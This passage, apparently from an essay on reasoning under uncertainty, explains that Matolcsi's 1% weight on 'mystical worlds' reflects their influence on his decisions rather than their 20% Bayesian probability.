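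The final 1% therefore measures how much mystical worlds should affect Matolcsi's decisions, not how surprised he should be to find himself in one. His chance of finding himself in one is still 20% on the Bayesian version of his figures. Someone who uses weights this way can't conclude that a scenario won't happen just because it has little influence on their plans. Matolcsi thinks the mystical worlds give him some reason to cultivate wisdom and virtue, and perhaps to call his grandparents a little more often.
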